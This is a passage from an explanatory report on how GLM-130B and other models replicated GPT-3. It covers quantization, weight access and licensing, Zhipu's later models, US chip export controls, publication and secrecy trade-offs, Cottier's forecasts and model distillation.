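On August 24, the team published a version that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This reduced the memory needed to about 70 gigabytes, so the model could run on four RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards, generating about 16 tokens per second. Its MMLU score stayed at 44.8, and its LAMBADA score fell only from 80.2 to 79.5. Four bits allow only 16 levels for each weight, so the method loses less precision when the weights lie close together. The team found that GLM-130B's weights were more tightly clustered than those of BLOOM, which failed when compressed the same way.

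Zeng and colleagues also made an ethical case for openness. They accepted that people could use such models for fraud, propaganda or harassment. But they argued that only governments and large companies could afford to train one, and that there was no guarantee those organizations would do no harm. Outsiders with access to the weights could study a model's flaws and develop ways to detect machine-written text. The team did not try to estimate whether these benefits would outweigh the misuse.

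The August announcement called GLM-130B's weights "publicly available", but on October 13 Cottier found that people had to request them through an application form that looked very similar to Meta's form for OPT-175B. The Tsinghua team had itself waited months for access to OPT-175B without approval, and had to take that model's scores from Meta's paper. Cottier concluded in November that no model was both clearly better than GPT-3 and immediately available for anyone to download, though GLM-130B came very close.

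The terms of use were also narrow. *The GLM-130B License*, by the GLM-130B Model Team, allows only non-commercial research and forbids military use. Even so, about 1,000 organizations in 70 countries requested the model between August 2022 and March 2023, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba, according to Dong (2023) in *The GLM LLMs*. He does not say how many requests the team approved. The code was easier to get, under a standard open-source license.

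### Zhipu since GLM-130B

On March 14, 2023, the developers launched ChatGLM, a chatbot based on GLM-130B. They also released the weights of a 6-billion-parameter version, which needs only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the project's GitHub page, *GLM-130B*. OpenAI announced GPT-4 the same day. Dong, one of GLM-130B's team leaders, acknowledged in his slides that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were still a generation ahead.

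In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a license, which the department will normally refuse. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the department accused the companies of advancing China's military modernization through AI research, but gave no details. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral (2025). Export controls had already restricted Zhipu's access to NVIDIA's best chips.

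The listing did not stop Zhipu, now called Z.ai internationally, from improving its models or raising money. In June 2026, its GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). In September, the company completed a financing round of about $5 billion, according to *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (TechNode, 2026).

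In August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 300 billion parameters. It scored 57 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and cost about a fortieth as much. These figures come from a Chinese state news site's report, *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so Zhipu was near the frontier but still behind it.

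Zhipu also announced that GLM-5.3-Flash runs entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese chips handled all user requests during an anonymous public trial. Both statements are about running the finished model, so they don't establish which chips Zhipu used to train it.

Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, became available to subscribers on November 23, 2026. It can interpret images and take in a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). At launch, Zhipu had not published the model's size, design or full benchmark results. It had disclosed far more about GLM-130B, including its training logs.

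## What the two cases imply for chip controls and for publishing research

### What slowed developers down

Cottier concludes that access to computing was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. He says publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped developers up the most, then sponsored computing, then open-source tools for training large models.

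Cottier bases the ranking of obstacles largely on cost. In the Rethink Priorities study, he estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81. Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the computing bill. The comparison probably understates the importance of expertise, because it includes salaries but not the difficulty of hiring people who have trained such models before. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that a university's main problem would be recruiting engineers to write the code.

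The cost of matching GPT-3 fell quickly. The ranges in this table are Cottier's 90% intervals.

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips explain much of the sevenfold drop in the first row. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, against 21% for GPT-3. Together, the two differences make training about 5.6 times cheaper. Under DeepMind's revised scaling law, developers could cut the cost by a further factor of three by training a smaller model on more text. Cottier put the cost of such a run at $0.29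 million on the developer's own chips, or $0.96 million on rented ones.

Expertise and money are partly interchangeable, which he shows with a simple formula:

project cost = K × Q × P × D / U

At the full rental price and peak speed of A100 chips, GPT-3's final training run would cost about $0.82 million. A top lab with its own chips might pay 30% of that price per operation, reach 50% of peak speed, and use twice the final run's computing over the whole project, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might pay 63% of the price, reach 30% of peak speed, and use five times the final run's computing, for a total of $8.6 million. Cottier concluded that by May 2022, only leading labs could have matched GPT-3 for $2 million, but four people with two years' combined experience could have done it for about $10 million.

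EleutherAI is Cottier's main example of a team that had too few chips. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told him that computing had held the team back more than talent. Black saw a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary talent and lacked only computing. Stella Biderman, another lead developer, also described the team as "quite compute-constrained". Google's free chips had not been enough, and the team's later sponsor, CoreWeave, had a limited budget and faced a chip shortage. Both developers' accounts conflict with an objection from a commenter on the study's LessWrong summary, who argued that EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3 but partly chose not to.

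Both accounts may be partly true, since a team can lack chips and also doubt whether to continue. But the disagreement matters because Cottier had few failures to learn from. He acknowledges that he could not observe the organizations that decided not to try.

### The case for limiting computing

Cottier thinks computing power is a better input to restrict than data or algorithmic ideas for anyone trying to slow the spread of dangerous AI. He expects progress to keep requiring more of it, and he considers it the easiest of the three to govern. Chips are physical goods made by a few manufacturers, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or read a paper. He defers to earlier researchers on specific policies.

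He also argues for intervening when developers train models, not when they run them. At first he estimated that even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would need only 20% as much computing as developing it. In February 2023 he withdrew this estimate after learning that large AI companies spend more computing on running models than on training them. He kept the recommendation because a developer has to pay for a training run up front but can expand a service gradually.

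The GLM-130B case supports his view that computing power was the main obstacle. Its developers had a method and working code but could not begin the full run until Zhipu.AI lent them 768 A100s.

PanGu-α supports it less clearly. The team had access to thousands of Huawei's chips but probably stopped training early. Cottier thinks it about equally likely that the team ran out of time, ran out of money, or hit a technical problem it couldn't fix. The case does show that a chip designer can do without NVIDIA. But Huawei still needed TSMC to make the chips, so the United States could cut off its supply through TSMC.

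### What chip controls have done since

Both teams finished before the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on October 7, 2022, so neither case tests those controls. The new rule required a license to send China advanced AI chips, including the A100, and many of the tools for making such chips. It would not necessarily have stopped a project like GLM-130B, since it did not remove the A100s already in China. Its chip limits also applied only to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

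The department closed this gap in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a similar variant of NVIDIA's newer H100, to train V3, which it released in December 2024. V3 is sparse, with about 37 billion parameters active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's total. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The first version of the controls was too weak to stop Chinese developers from training well above GPT-3's scale, but the shortage of chips still constrained at least one of the best of them.

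US policy has since tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It allowed sales again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Chinese developers are also using more chips from Chinese companies, notably Huawei's Ascend series, according to Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*. Hugging Face recommends that developers disclose their training and serving hardware with every model.

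Training spread over many sites also challenges controls on computing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that developers could split their computing into pieces too small to attract a regulator's attention, and that governments would find such runs harder to detect or shut down. It nevertheless concludes that export controls remain relevant, which makes sense because a distributed run still needs chips.

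### Falling costs help leaders too

Even strict controls would not keep a fixed level of ability out of reach for long, because training gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of this. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that each developer gets better performance for the same money. The paper gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 to train to the same accuracy in 2021. A student could now afford the 2017 result, but a company with $1,000 to spend could get a better classifier.

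Leaders can stay ahead while their old abilities spread. That is roughly what happened with GLM-130B, which caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020 when Google already had the much stronger PaLM. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may lose their advantage where performance hits a ceiling and a better model is no longer more useful. In contests such as trading, however, a small advantage may be worth a lot.

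They conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter a dangerous ability first, so governments have some time to prepare before it becomes widely available. Leading developers could use that time to build defenses, such as tools that find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This may not work in biology, since even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

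The basic framework assumes that every developer keeps its spending constant, has equal access to new efficiency methods, and can use only models it trained itself. In practice, leaders have increased their spending and kept some methods secret, which widens their lead. But others can download open models or learn from the outputs of a leader's models, which narrows it. The framework is useful for thinking about chip controls, but it can't predict how large the lead will be.

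### How much publication helped

Cottier concludes that attention to a result matters as much as its publication. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020, without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their peak until July 11 and reached that peak later in the month, after early users had posted demonstrations on Twitter.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they didn't know how useful it would be, and he guesses that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. His evidence is thin. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising.

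Files and technical details had smaller effects on their own. Cottier, in *Publication decisions for large language models*, gives these best guesses:

| What a developer shares | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | saved 8% of the computing needed to replicate it |
| GPT-3's training code, had OpenAI released it | would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them | lack of these delayed EleutherAI by four weeks |
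| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | sped up progress on particular tasks by two weeks, with little effect on training more advanced models |

He ranks algorithmic ideas as the most harmful thing to publish and software tools near the bottom, but he ranks tools first among the things that helped others rebuild closed models. The two rankings are compatible if he has different developers in mind. A new idea can help a leading lab go further, while a tool mostly saves a follower from writing code that the leaders already have. GLM-130B's developers were followers, and the many parts they borrowed fit the second ranking better.

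Secrecy would probably have delayed other developers by months rather than years. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

### Secrecy, limited access and open release

Cottier makes several recommendations, which he considers probably worthwhile but wants others to study further:

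- Leading labs should talk privately about the risks of revealing important algorithmic ideas.
- Developers should stop releasing large new datasets, and could instead let others train models on the data without receiving a copy.
- Labs should invest more in protecting their research from theft and leaks.
- Developers of the most advanced models should offer structured access, such as an online interface, if the benefits to research or commerce are large enough.

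He expects only modest results from the private talks. If respected researchers organized them well, he sees a 20% chance that leading labs would publish one fewer insight per year as important as DeepMind's scaling law.

Developers can also choose options between secrecy and full release. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studies OpenAI's "staged release" of GPT-2, in which the company released increasingly capable versions over time. Cottier thinks OpenAI limited the spread of GPT-3 more successfully than that of GPT-2 because GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train and OpenAI released no smaller versions.

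Supporters of open release reply that outsiders need the weights to study a model properly. Meta's OPT team argued that restricted access had hindered work on bias, toxicity and reliability. BigScience wanted universities, nonprofits and small companies to be able to study large models, and EleutherAI hoped to help safety researchers. Cottier partly agrees, saying that an online interface is enough for many studies but that researchers who examine a model's internal workings need the weights. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of relevant research.

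The Tsinghua team's long wait for OPT-175B shows a risk of requiring researchers to apply for access. Cottier had estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify and that Meta could approve all of them in the first year. A developer that reviews applications slowly, or favors some groups, can lose much of the scientific benefit of sharing a model.

Cottier's estimates are a fairly good argument for releasing models well behind the frontier. He thinks such releases help researchers a lot and barely speed up the leaders. They also help less advanced developers and people who want to misuse a model, so whether to release one depends on how dangerous it is. Restricting access to the best models also has limits. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* points out that as training gets cheaper, dangerous abilities can spread even if leading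 developers never release their weights.

### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

Cottier correctly predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading language model developers would become more closed. The GPT-3 paper had given the model's size, architecture and hyperparameters, but OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld all of these, along with the training compute and how the company built its dataset. Google also stopped publishing the size of its best models. OpenAI released the weights of two language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, but these were not its strongest.

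Cottier also gave a 70% chance that for the next five years, at least one developer would match the best language models within a year and deliberately spread the results. His forecast has held up so far. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which was comparable on many tests to the o1 model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Cottier had named Meta as a candidate, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China.

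He probably underestimated how many new developers would reach GPT-3's scale. He reasoned that a threefold fall in cost would let about ten times as many developers afford a GPT-3-like model. About 10 had built one by August 2022, so he first estimated around 100 more by August 2024, then cut this to 20 because expertise was scarce.

Epoch AI counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, from 18 countries, by April 2024. The count is only an indirect test, because it includes sparse models, non-text systems, and several models from the same developer. But the newcomers were many and varied, including the financial data company Bloomberg, the startups Mistral, MosaicML and 01.AI, and DeepSeek. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens, using about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. In the period Cottier studied, no state laboratory was publicly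 known to have built such a model alone. He may have overestimated how long the shortage of expertise would last.

### Distillation and the gap in 2026

Chinese developers now follow the leaders more closely than they did in GPT-3's time. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, probably the first Chinese model as powerful as GPT-3, appeared 17 months after it. Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are still some months behind the frontier.

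One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, code or training data. Distillation without the consent of the stronger model's owner doesn't fit any of Cottier's four mechanisms. The new model can have a different architecture, so it is not a replication either.

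On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic use their terms of service to restrict distilling their models to build competing ones.

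In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The answer affects both of Cottier's main recommendations. Structured access keeps a model's weights private but gives customers its outputs, so a lab that wants to prevent distillation also has to detect customers who collect outputs in bulk. If the US official is right, stopping those customers would widen the gap considerably. If distillation is only one of several causes, Chinese developers would keep much of their progress without distillation, and their supply of chips would matter more.
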